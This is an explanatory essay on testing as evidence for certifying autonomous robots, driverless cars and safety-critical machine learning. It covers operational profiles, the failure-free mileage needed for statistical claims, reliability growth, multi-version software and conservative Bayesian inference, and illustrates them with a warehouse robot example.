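# Testing as evidence for the safety and certification of autonomous robots and safety-critical AI

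## What a safety claim says and what testing is asked to show

Safety assurance means showing that a machine which could hurt people is safe enough to operate. It was developed for machines whose behaviour engineers had specified in advance, such as train brakes, reactor shutdown systems and autopilots. Driverless cars, mobile robots and some new aircraft functions now get part of their behaviour from training on data, which changes what testing them can show. In the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an expert committee defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is. It calls a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates for that use, so a safe system may still carry some risk.

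Suppose a warehouse robot carries shelves to packing stations and must stop before it touches a person. A neural network marks the people in each camera image, and a short conventional program applies the brakes when a marked person comes too close. The network is a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data (official texts often say "learning-enabled component"). The manufacturer states that the robot may work only indoors, on dry level floors, with the lights on, at up to 1.5 metres per second. These conditions on place, weather, speed and users are its *operational design domain*, or ODD. The term comes from the road vehicle standard SAE J3016, which *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* quotes. An ODD lists conditions but not how often they occur. The *operational profile* gives the frequency of each kind of situation in real use,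 such as a worker crossing at a corner a hundred times a shift or kneeling behind a pallet once a month.

Engineers test the robot in *scenarios*, which are described situations with parameters such as speeds and distances. In one scenario, a person in a grey coat steps out from behind a rack three metres ahead, at walking pace. The *test oracle* is the rule or person that decides whether the outcome was correct, perhaps a contact sensor on a dummy. *Verification* checks that the robot meets its written requirements, while *validation* checks that meeting them makes the robot fit and safe for its real use. For the braking program, the engineers might try *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a model of a system has a stated property in every case the model allows. They might also add a *runtime monitor*, a simpler component that checks a complex one during operation and overrides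 it when the system is about to break a safety condition. The monitor could be a laser scanner that stops the robot for any object in its path, regardless of the network's output.

The *failure rate* is the expected number of dangerous failures per hour, per mile or per demand, where a demand is an occasion when the function has to act. *Confidence* is how strongly the evidence supports a claim about that rate, and statisticians use the word in two senses. In the classical sense, 95 percent confidence that the rate is below some bound means that a robot with a rate at or above the bound would produce a test record this good at most 5 percent of the time. In the Bayesian sense, it means there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below the bound, given the test results and what the assessor believed before the tests.

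The manufacturer presents its safety claim in a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the robot is acceptably safe for a stated use. Each part of the robot has an *assurance level*, which sets how much evidence the part needs according to the harm its failure could cause. The braking program, for example, gets a high level and the battery display a low one. *Certification* is the formal decision by an authority or an accredited body that the robot meets the rules for its use.

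### From passed tests to safe use

Suppose the robot has stopped in time in all of 2,000 test runs. To conclude that it meets its requirements, we need assumptions that the test log does not contain. We need more such assumptions to conclude that it is safe in use, and both sets are easy to overlook.

Even saying that the robot passed means assuming that the manufacturer ships the version it tested and that the oracle judged correctly. Simon Burton, a safety director at the car supplier Bosch, wrote in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020) that pass criteria are a particular difficulty in automated driving, because nobody has a detailed specification of the right behaviour under all possible conditions. The criterion for the robot as a whole is simply whether contact occurs, but the criterion for its network is harder to set because someone has to decide whether the visible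 half of a person behind a rack should count as a person.

The claim that a robot meets its requirements covers runs that nobody has made. Inferring from tested cases to untested ones is often reasonable for physical objects, since a shelf that holds 100 kilograms will hold 90. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a study of how to justify trust in critical software, points out that software lacks this continuity, so a pass on one input is little evidence of a pass on similar inputs. If a component is small enough to test on every possible input, testing amounts to proof. Otherwise, engineers need either an analysis that covers the untested cases or a statistical argument from a sample of possible inputs.

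Concluding that a robot is safe in use because it meets its written requirement takes assumptions about the world outside the robot. Suppose the requirement is to brake when a person is within 1.5 metres. At its full speed of 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels 0.45 metres in the 0.3 seconds before the brakes engage. If the brakes then slow it by 1.5 metres per second every second, it travels another 0.75 metres, stopping after 1.2 metres with 0.3 metres to spare. On a wet floor that halves the braking, it needs 1.95 metres to stop. Even on a dry floor, a person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.95 metres in the 1.3 seconds it takes to stop. In both cases, the robot can meet its requirement and still hit someone.

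An accident of this kind happened at Warsaw in September 1993, when an Airbus A320 touched down on a wet runway and aquaplaned. For nine seconds its software kept reverse thrust disabled because the expected signs of ground contact were missing, and the aircraft overran the runway and hit an embankment. In the National Research Council's account, the missing sign was compression of both main landing gears. Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, gives a version he admits is simplified, in which the missing sign was the turning of the wheels. Both accounts conclude that the software met its specification, but that the specification rested on a false belief about what an aircraft's sensors always detect on the ground. The Council uses "requirement" for the effect wanted in the physical world and "specification" for the rule for the software, though it concedes that ordinary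 usage blurs the distinction.

Assumptions that have held for years can also fail. The Council imagines a factory protection system that is allowed to fail once in a thousand demands, assuming the plant will call on it at most ten times a year. That works out at one failure a century. If the plant instead calls on it ten times a day, the same system will fail three or four times a year.

The Council holds that a claim of dependability must be explicit and backed by evidence. An explicit claim should specify the property as an effect in the physical world, how much people will depend on it (preferably as a number), and the conditions it assumes. A railway might tolerate a signal that wrongly shows "stop" once in 10,000 hours, but a wrong "go" only once in 100 million hours. "The robot detects people reliably" is not explicit enough. An explicit version would be "On dry floors, among people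 who walk no faster than 1.5 metres per second, the moving robot touches someone less than once in ten million hours." An inspector who finds a wet floor would then know that the claim no longer applies.

The Council counted a clean test run as evidence only to the extent that someone had justified its relevance to the property in question. Some certification schemes imply that a sufficiently burdensome development process delivers less than one failure per billion hours, and the Council wrote that such claims "have no scientific basis." It recommended combining tests with analysis and confining each critical property to a few small components. It acknowledged that some systems society will want may be impossible to build to this standard.

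### Finding faults and estimating how often the system fails

Testers do two jobs, often with the same equipment. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*, distinguish debug testing, which probes software for defects so that developers can remove them, from operational testing, which assesses how reliable the software already is. A failure is welcome in debug testing because it leads to a repair, but in operational testing it counts against the software's reliability. Jackson observes that many programmers mistakenly feel more confident after finding bugs, when each one is evidence that there are more to be found.

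Estimation depends on the operational profile. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the probability that a network N fails on a random demand as

pfd = Σ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] × Op(x)

The sum runs over every possible input x. The correct answer is f(x), the bracket is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and Op(x) is the probability that the input occurs in real use. Each error is therefore weighted by how often its input occurs, and errors on inputs that never occur add nothing. The formula does not separate dangerous errors from harmless ones, such as mistaking a coat on a hook for a person, which only wastes time. A safety estimate has to count only the dangerous errors.

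Suppose that one in a hundred of the robot's encounters with people happens in a dim aisle, and that the network misses one person in ten there and nobody elsewhere. The true failure rate is then one in a thousand encounters. A thousand tests drawn at random from normal use will include about ten in the dim aisle and produce one miss on average, with a 37 percent chance of none. This sample is representative, but it gives the engineers almost nothing to repair. A thousand tests in the dim aisle alone will produce about a hundred misses, which is plenty to learn from, but the resulting failure rate of 10 percent is a hundred times the rate in normal use. A collection of odd cases can also make the robot look safer than it is. If the robot passes them all, the engineers still can't calculate a failure rate without knowing what share of normal use those cases represent.

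Safety engineers cannot simply rely on a representative sample. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) lists reasons for debug testing, including that a precise operational profile is often unavailable and that systems requiring high reliability must be searched for rare bugs. Random sampling is a poor way to find such bugs.

Weighting the results eases the conflict. If the testers know that the dim aisle accounts for 1 percent of encounters, they can run 500 of their 1,000 tests there, find about 50 misses, and multiply the resulting 10 percent by 0.01 to recover the true rate of one in a thousand. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) builds on this idea with a method called DeepEST. It draws most of its tests from inputs that look suspicious, either because the network's confidence is low or because they lie far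 from the training data. It picks the rest at random, then corrects the final estimate for the uneven sampling. On five combinations of network and dataset, DeepEST exposed 5 to 30 times more errors than existing sampling methods with the same number of tests, and its accuracy estimates were about as precise.

The correction assumes that the pool of inputs matches real use. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021) warns that the operational profile may not match developers' existing data and can change after deployment. If the warehouse adds a night shift, a tenth of encounters may occur in the dim aisle, which would make the old estimate ten times too low.

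### From requirement to code to test

Testers of conventional software do not have to rely on sampling alone. The rule "brake when the measured distance falls below 1.5 metres" appears in the requirements, in the design and, as a comparison, in a few lines of code. Testers can try it at 1.49 and 1.51 metres. An auditor can trace each requirement to its code and tests, and each line of code back to a requirement, which exposes any function that nobody asked for.

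Coverage measures record how much of the code the tests have exercised. The most critical avionics software must reach modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Coverage does not prove that the code is free of faults. The National Research Council cites a study in which even this expensive measure did not guarantee the discovery of a class of bugs that automatic code analysis finds easily. Still, when a test fails, programmers can usually trace the failure to something they can read and correct.

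No line of code in the robot's network describes a person. The designers used learning because nobody knows how to write such a description in terms of pixels. The National Academies committee states that the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples, and Bensalem and colleagues quote a slogan to the same effect, "data is the new specification". But each example specifies the right answer only for itself. If no training image shows a worker in a hooded rain cape, the specification doesn't cover that case, even though the ODD includes it. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* treats data outside the training distribution but inside the ODD as a distinct class of defect.

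The link from specification to code is also lost. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers to reduce errors on the examples, and no particular group of those numbers implements "detect a kneeling person". According to Bensalem and colleagues, neurons lack the clear meaning that variables have in a program, so coverage measures borrowed from software testing may have no relation to the property under test. If a tester reports that the tests activated 95 percent of the neurons, the auditor still can't tell which requirement that result supports.

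A failed test of a neural network does not lead testers to a faulty line of code. The usual repair is to add data and retrain, which can change the network's answers on images it used to get right. The Council's rule for ordinary software was that a modified system is a new system, whose evidence someone must re-examine, and retraining modifies a great deal at once. Testers also cannot assume that a network will treat similar inputs alike. The National Academies committee shows a photograph of a school bus that a network classified correctly until a change invisible to the human eye made it answer "ostrich". Testers can still trace a failed test to a faulty line in the braking program or the laser scanner's stop function, which is a good reason to rely on those parts for safety as much as possible.

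### How rare a failure has to be

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for makers of large airplanes, ties the permitted probability of a failure condition to its severity. A catastrophic condition, which would kill several people and usually destroy the airplane, must be "extremely improbable", meaning an average probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less per flight hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. For "hazardous" conditions, one step down in severity, the figure is one in ten million per flight hour.

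The target of less than one occurrence per billion flight hours applies to each failure condition separately. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems accounted for roughly four accidents in every ten million flight hours, and the objective was to reduce this to fewer than one. A typical large aircraft was assumed to have about a hundred failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and dividing the objective equally among them gives the target for each.

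Manufacturers support such a figure mainly by calculation. If two failures are independent and have probabilities of one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 in a given hour, the probability of both in that hour is one in a billion. The FAA treats the result as an aid to engineering judgment and warns that meeting the numerical target is some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough. It also distinguishes failures from errors, which are mistakes in requirements, design or implementation. Manufacturers address errors through development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct them.

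Learned components are far from these numbers. The National Academies committee compares the best accuracy it reports on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, which is 97 percent, with an expected error rate of 10⁻⁹ for safety-critical systems, and concludes that existing learning methods cannot close the gap alone. The comparison is rough because ImageNet errors are counted per image and aviation failures per hour. A robot that misses a person in one frame may detect them in the next, or may miss them in every frame if the rain cape is the cause.

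The usual benchmark for autonomous road vehicles is the safety record of human drivers. *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, estimates that 36,640 people died in 2025, or 1.10 per hundred million vehicle miles, down from 1.19 the year before. *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, an NHTSA press release of November 10, gives an estimated rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. The familiar round figure of one death per hundred million miles is therefore about right, though it makes human drivers look slightly safer than the full-year rate does.

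Driving a hundred million miles at an average of 30 miles per hour takes about 3.3 million hours, so the aviation target is roughly 300 times stricter. But the road rate counts deaths from every cause, including drunk driving, while the aviation target covers a single failure condition in a single type of aircraft. A promise to be "as safe as a human driver" is not yet an explicit claim in the Council's sense, because the national average mixes motorways with city streets, old cars with new ones, and clear days with ice.

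## How much failure-free operation a safety claim needs

The most direct evidence that a machine rarely fails is a long record of operation without a failure, such as the warehouse robot's 2,000 clean test runs. A short calculation gives the lowest failure rate that can be claimed from such a record. For the rates society expects of aircraft and cars, the record has to be very long.

### The 3/r rule

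Suppose a machine fails at a constant rate of r per hour, however long it has been running. When r is small, its chance of getting through one hour is about 1 − r. Its chance of getting through t hours is 1 − r multiplied by itself t times, which is very close to

P(no failure in t hours) = exp(−rt)

For 95 percent confidence, in the classical sense, that the rate is below r, this chance must be no more than 5 percent. Setting exp(−rt) equal to 0.05 gives rt = 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20, so the test must last

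t = 3/r

For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. For a function that acts only on demand, t is the number of demands instead of hours. The robot's 2,000 failure-free runs therefore support, at 95 percent confidence, a failure rate below 3 in 2,000, or about one run in 670.

Showing that a system meets the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. For cars, *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, starts from the 2013 US traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance cars would have to drive without a death, about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

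A car that is as safe as a human driver has only a 5 percent chance of passing this test by covering 275 million miles without a death. The chance is 22 percent for a car twice as safe and 74 percent for one ten times as safe. A car is therefore likely to pass only if it is far safer than the claim requires.

### One failure, and a modest improvement

The claim can still be supported if a single death occurs during testing, but it requires more miles. A car that causes deaths at a rate of r per mile has a probability of exp(−rt) × (1 + rt) of causing at most one death in t miles. That probability falls to 5 percent when rt reaches 4.74, so a test that allows one death needs 435 million miles, and one that allows two needs 578 million.

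The company has to decide how many deaths the test will allow before it starts. Suppose it plans for 275 million miles without a death, has one death, and then drives another 160 million miles to reach the total required when one death is allowed. A car with exactly the human fatality rate now has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent, so the company can no longer claim 95 percent confidence.

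In practice, engineers would also repair whatever caused the death. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, points out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that the record before the repair doesn't show the repair's effect. To be conservative, he advises treating the repaired program as new and counting only the failure-free time since the last change. Under this rule, the car would have to start its 275 million miles again.

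Showing that a car is slightly safer than human drivers takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a car whose true death rate is 20 percent below theirs would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing, at 95 percent confidence, that it is safer at all. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the car about 99. A count of 99 typically varies by about 10 through chance, so the gap of 25 is just large enough to detect. Halving the improvement more than quadruples the distance, and an improvement of 5 percent requires 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for the hundred cars.

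Even these figures are based on a known and fixed rate of deaths from human driving. That rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. Those changes are larger than the improvement over human driving that the tests are meant to demonstrate.

### Why debugging records and duplicate programs don't shorten the test

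Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, worked through the same problem for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). For a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, they calculated that testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure with one copy of the system, 114,000 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000. They thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

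Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs slowly. If the system takes one reading a day and each test lasts a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. A digital flight control system takes ten or more readings a second, so there is no idle time to skip. Testers also have to judge whether each output was correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

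Another shortcut is to extrapolate from the history of debugging. A *reliability growth model* uses the times between successive failures, as programmers repair each fault, to estimate the reliability of the latest version. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 with one bug removed to 0.0008 with six removed. Their target was about 3 failures per million billion inputs. If the trend continued, the programmers would reach that target after removing 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the time to find the last bug needed to reach the target ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

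Testing finds the frequent faults first, so reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. In Littlewood's figures for one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing. Raising it to 1,054 seconds, less than four times as long, took nearly twelve times as much testing. In a set of large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. A better reliability growth model would not solve this, because the information it would need is in failures that nobody has yet seen.

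Another proposal, borrowed from hardware, is to have several teams write the same program separately and have a voter take the majority answer. Suppose that each of three versions fails once in a million executions and that the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, two of them fail together about three times in a trillion executions, so the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Each version needs only a modest amount of testing because the system's low failure rate comes from multiplying the versions' failure probabilities. Butler and Finelli showed that, without independence, the same test results are compatible with anything from no system failures to about one in a hundred hours.

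Independent failure is a poor assumption for separately written versions of a program. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, which failed on average 7 times in 10,000 inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence predicts, partly because people make similar mistakes and some inputs are hard for everyone. Voting among versions still helps somewhat. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, cite an analysis of the same data in which a vote among three versions cut failures by a factor of 5 to 9. If versions had failed independently at the same average rate, the vote would have cut failures by a factor of nearly 500.

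Engineers also cannot establish independence by testing the versions together. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the chance of system failure by a factor of over 300. Independence is also doubtful when a runtime monitor checks a learned component, because the same situation may cause both to fail.

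### What failure-free hours predict

In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the problem from the Bayesian side. They imagined an observer who knows almost nothing about a program and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, low rates have become more plausible than high ones. Averaging the program's chance of survival over all the rates, weighted by their new plausibility, gives

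P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000, and about a 9 percent chance of running for another 10,000. To claim an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, an observer must already have seen the program run for a billion hours without failing.

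This is consistent with the 3/r rule, which gives 95 percent confidence after the same 1,000 hours that the failure rate is below 3 per 1,000 hours. A program failing at 3 per 1,000 hours would have only a 5 percent chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure. Much lower rates are also plausible, and the chance averaged over all plausible rates is one half.

Littlewood and Strigini conceded that such ignorance is unrealistic, because engineers usually have some grounds for trusting what they build. They therefore calculated how much confidence an observer would need before a failure-free test of 1,000 hours to believe afterward that the system had a 50 percent chance of running for a million hours without failure. In one of their examples, the observer had to start by believing the chance was 46 percent, so the test added only four percentage points.

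A good record for the development method does not justify that trust either. If a method has met its reliability target in all of n earlier projects, and the observer had no prior view of it, the expected chance of success on the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of missing its target. The paper noted that hardly anyone had collected evidence of whether projects met their reliability targets.

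They considered the aviation target itself reasonable. At one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of having at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But they objected that nobody could show before service that complex software met the target. One alternative was to design the larger system so that it did not depend on such software. UK nuclear guidance, for example, never credited safety-critical software with better than one failure in 10,000 demands.

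In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their paper from twenty years earlier and found its message still valid. Computers had become cheap enough to simulate very long tests, but the test equipment and the oracle were now the main sources of doubt. A billion simulated hours are weak evidence if there is a reasonable chance that the simulator is wrong. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed UK reactor was to fail no more than once in a billion demands, against once in ten million for the Sizewell B power station two decades earlier. The earlier paper had often been cited for a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but Littlewood and Strigini explained that they had set no such limit, because what testers can show depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible.

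### What the calculation assumes

The 3/r rule holds only if the tests follow the operational profile. If a car kills people only in snow, and customers drive in snow ten times as often as the testers did, its death rate could be ten times the bound calculated from its failure-free tests.

Evidence from one setting can still support a safety claim in another, though it may count for much less. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely through autumn and winter and will now drive in the same city in spring and summer. The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the least favourable starting belief that fits what the assessor can justify. In its example, when the assessor is 90 percent confident that the new season is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace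 only about 120 summer ones.

Someone must also recognise every failure. If the oracle detects only a random half of them, a clean record supports a bound on the failure rate twice as high as the tester thinks. If it always misses one kind of failure, no amount of operation will provide evidence about that kind. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a monitor that can allow a car's planned movement or intervene. When the monitor brakes and no accident follows, an analyst has to reconstruct what the car would otherwise have done to determine whether braking was necessary. They also show that logs which count failures without separating missed dangers from needless interventions can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

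The system also has to stay the same, so under Littlewood's advice a retrained network's record starts again at zero. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives software updates and changing environments as two reasons why, on real roads, the failure rate may not be constant and miles may not be independent.

Daniels and Tudor think it is usually wrong to assume that software has a constant failure rate, even when nobody changes the software. Their examples include a counter that works 65,535 times and fails on the next count, and a program that mishandles 29 February. If that program started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. They add that running a million copies for an hour each provides no evidence about the second hour.

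Littlewood defends the use of probability on the grounds that a fault always shows itself on the same input, but nobody knows when that input will arrive. This argument works well for a pedestrian in a rain cape, who turns up unpredictably, but badly for a date or a counter. Those may make every copy of the system fail at once, so a large fleet provides little more evidence than a single machine. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Strigini (2025) accepts that the calculation's assumption of an unchanging system and environment is normally false. He still finds the calculation useful as a best case, because a record that is too short under ideal assumptions is also too short under realistic ones.

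### Modest targets and large fleets

Testing can show that a system meets a modest reliability target. To show with 99 percent confidence that a protection system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, testers need about 46,000 failure-free demands. Littlewood reports that engineers ran such a test on the software of Sizewell B's primary protection system, though only after the regulator had licensed it. A simpler hard-wired system backed up the software, and a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands proved enough for the plant. An annex to IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, applies the same arithmetic to existing software in continuous use. At 95 percent confidence, the lowest assurance level takes 3 million failure-free hours and the highest takes 3 billion.

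Car makers could also measure something more common than deaths. Bishop (2016) responded to the RAND report in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, arguing that crashes were the better measure and that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each, or 1 million miles in total, would be enough to show parity. Kalra and Paddock, who wrote the RAND report, put the requirement at 1.6 million failure-free miles for reported crashes and 3.9 million for reported injuries. Bishop argues that seat belts and airbags will keep most crashes from becoming deaths, as they do now. This is plausible but adds an assumption, because a driverless car could have fewer minor collisions than a human driver and still have more at high speed.

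A larger fleet also covers the required miles sooner. Derek Jones, to whom Strigini was replying, called RAND's fleet of 100 cars silly. Jones calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would take 14 years to cover 8.8 billion miles, the distance RAND gives for measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20 percent. The same fleet would cover 275 million miles in just over five months. But if the maker updates the software every month, each version covers only about 52 million miles. On its own, a month without a death would then support a claim no better than 5.8 deaths per 100 million miles.

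Strigini's main answer was that RAND had asked whether a car is safe enough to *allow* on the roads in large numbers, whereas Jones's fleet would already be there. He drew the same distinction for aircraft. Daniels and Tudor point out that in nearly 30 years, no loss of an airliner in passenger service was caused by software developed to the aviation standard DO-178B failing to implement its requirements correctly. This is good evidence about those aircraft, and some evidence for the way their makers work. But the authority certifying a new type of aircraft has to decide whether it will do as well before the aircraft has a service record.

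The same problem applies to the warehouse robot on a smaller scale. Its maker wants to claim that it touches someone less than once in ten million hours, and supporting that claim takes 30 million hours of operation without a contact. A thousand robots working around the clock, always with people walking among them, would need about three and a half years to accumulate those hours.

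## Combining test results with prior engineering evidence

Before a new machine begins its trials, its engineers have reviewed the design, run the software in simulation, perhaps proved that a small safety function is correct, and watched earlier models in service. The 3/r rule does not account for this evidence. It requires 275 million miles without a death whether or not the car has a carefully verified emergency stop.

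According to Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Western aviation authorities ask for no statistics about design faults in software, only a demonstration that the manufacturer followed demanding development practices. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of excellent production and for independent checks, including statistical testing. An assessor who has both development evidence and test results must still decide how strong a safety claim they support together.

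A design review does not measure failures per hour, but Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest how it bears on them. The aviation standard DO-178C sets 26 objectives for Level D software and 71 for Level A, the most critical. They argue that the extra work makes assessors more confident that the software has no dangerous faults at all. If a is the probability of that, and x is the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight, then

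P(no failure in n flights) = a + (1 − a)(1 − x)ⁿ

This never falls below a, however large n becomes, because software without faults never fails. If the software does have faults, flight tests without a failure make a large x unlikely.

To combine such beliefs with test results by Bayesian inference, the assessor has to write down a *prior*, which gives the probability of every possible failure rate before the tests. But design reviews and staff qualifications don't justify a whole curve of probabilities. Bishop and colleagues complain that even regulatory documents suggest picking a curve that looks plausible or makes the algebra easy. When tests produce few or no failures, that choice can largely determine the result.

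A manufacturer's choice of prior can determine how much road testing a car needs. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) describes a method in which the manufacturer represents simulation results, or the record of an earlier variant, as a gamma distribution by choosing its mean and standard deviation. In one example, the mean is half the permitted rate and the standard deviation is 0.32 times the permitted rate. If the permitted rate is the death rate for human driving, this prior alone gives 92 percent confidence that the car is safe enough, and driving 49 million miles without a death raises that to 95 percent. If the manufacturer instead chooses a standard deviation of 0.22 times the permitted rate, the prior alone gives 97 percent confidence and the car needs no road test. It is hard to see what simulation result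 would show which standard deviation is right.

### The worst prior that fits

In 2011, Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood and three co-authors introduced conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the assessor to state only one or two beliefs that the evidence supports, rather than a full prior distribution. For example, the assessor might state 90 percent confidence that a car causes at most one death in 900 million miles. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that leaves the least confidence after the tests, so every other prior that fits gives at least as much.

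Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, extended the method to road vehicles, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed it further. Suppose the assessor has prior confidence q that the death rate is at most e per mile, and wants to claim that it is at most p, which is a looser bound. After n miles without a death, confidence in the claim is at least

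q(1 − e)ⁿ / [q(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The worst prior allows only two possible rates. It assigns probability q to e, the good rate at which a clean record is least likely. It assigns the remaining 1 − q to a rate just above p, where a clean record is most likely among the rates that violate the claim. A car with a much higher rate would probably have killed someone during the trial.

Take p as the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and e as one tenth of that. The formula then gives these distances for 95 percent confidence:

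| Prior confidence q | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | none |
| 0.9 | 76 million |
| 0.8 | 159 million |
| 0.7 | 214 million |
| 0.5 | 300 million |
| 0.1 | 524 million |

The vehicle studies set e at one hundredth of the human rate. This barely changes the required mileage, which is 69 million miles for a q of 0.9 and 476 million for a q of 0.1. The method also works for modest claims. On their own, the warehouse robot's 2,000 failure-free runs supported a claim of at most one failure in 670 runs. An assessor who was already 90 percent confident that the rate was no higher than one in 10,000 could use the same runs to claim at most one in 2,100.

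The 275 million and 76 million mile figures come from different kinds of calculation, so the 199 million mile difference between them doesn't measure how much good engineering reduces the testing needed. A car just as dangerous as human drivers has a 5 percent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a 44 percent chance of covering 76 million. The shorter test is therefore much easier for a dangerous car to pass, and it is enough only because the assessor started with 10 percent doubt and the test has to halve it. Because the classical calculation never gives a probability that the car is safe, the 300 million miles required for a q of 0.5 also doesn't mean that weak engineering evidence is worse than none.

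The formula also has limits that more driving cannot remove. No amount of failure-free driving supports a bound lower than e, because the assessor gave no reason to believe in one. Having 95 percent confidence in a bound also does not limit how bad the car could be in the other 5 percent of cases. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) imagines that 90 percent of newly certified airliner types have an accident on at most one flight in ten million, but that 10 percent have one on one flight in a hundred. A passenger on a new type then faces about a one in a thousand chance of an accident on each flight, nearly all of it from the bad types. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as real systems whose assessments before operation were badly wrong.

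Assessors also can't reuse a worst-case prior for a different question. Zhao and colleagues show that the prior that is worst for confidence in a bound on the failure rate can give an optimistic expected failure rate, and vice versa.

### Deaths, and records that leave out the details

A single death raises the required mileage far more here than in the classical calculation. The classical requirement rises from 275 to 435 million miles, while the requirement with a q of 0.9 rises from 76 million to about 1.6 billion. This is because the assessor must also state a floor below which no real car's death rate could fall. The vehicle studies use one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. With a clean record, the floor makes no difference. After a death, the worst prior moves the 90 percent from e down to the floor, where a death is almost impossible, so the death greatly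 reduces that 90 percent. If the assessor could justify a floor of one death in 10¹² miles, the requirement would drop to about 920 million.

Prior evidence reduces the number of test miles required only if no deaths occur. As deaths increase, the method that uses it requires increasingly more miles than the classical method. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, after 43 deaths, supporting a claim of being 20 percent better than human drivers would require 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion by the classical method.

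The effect of a failure also depends on how much detail the records contain. Salako and Muhammad quantify this for their driving monitor, which can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. The assessor is 90 percent confident that the monitor fails at most about once in 9 billion decisions. As long as the monitor never fails, the assessor gets the same answer whether or not the logs distinguish the two types of failure.

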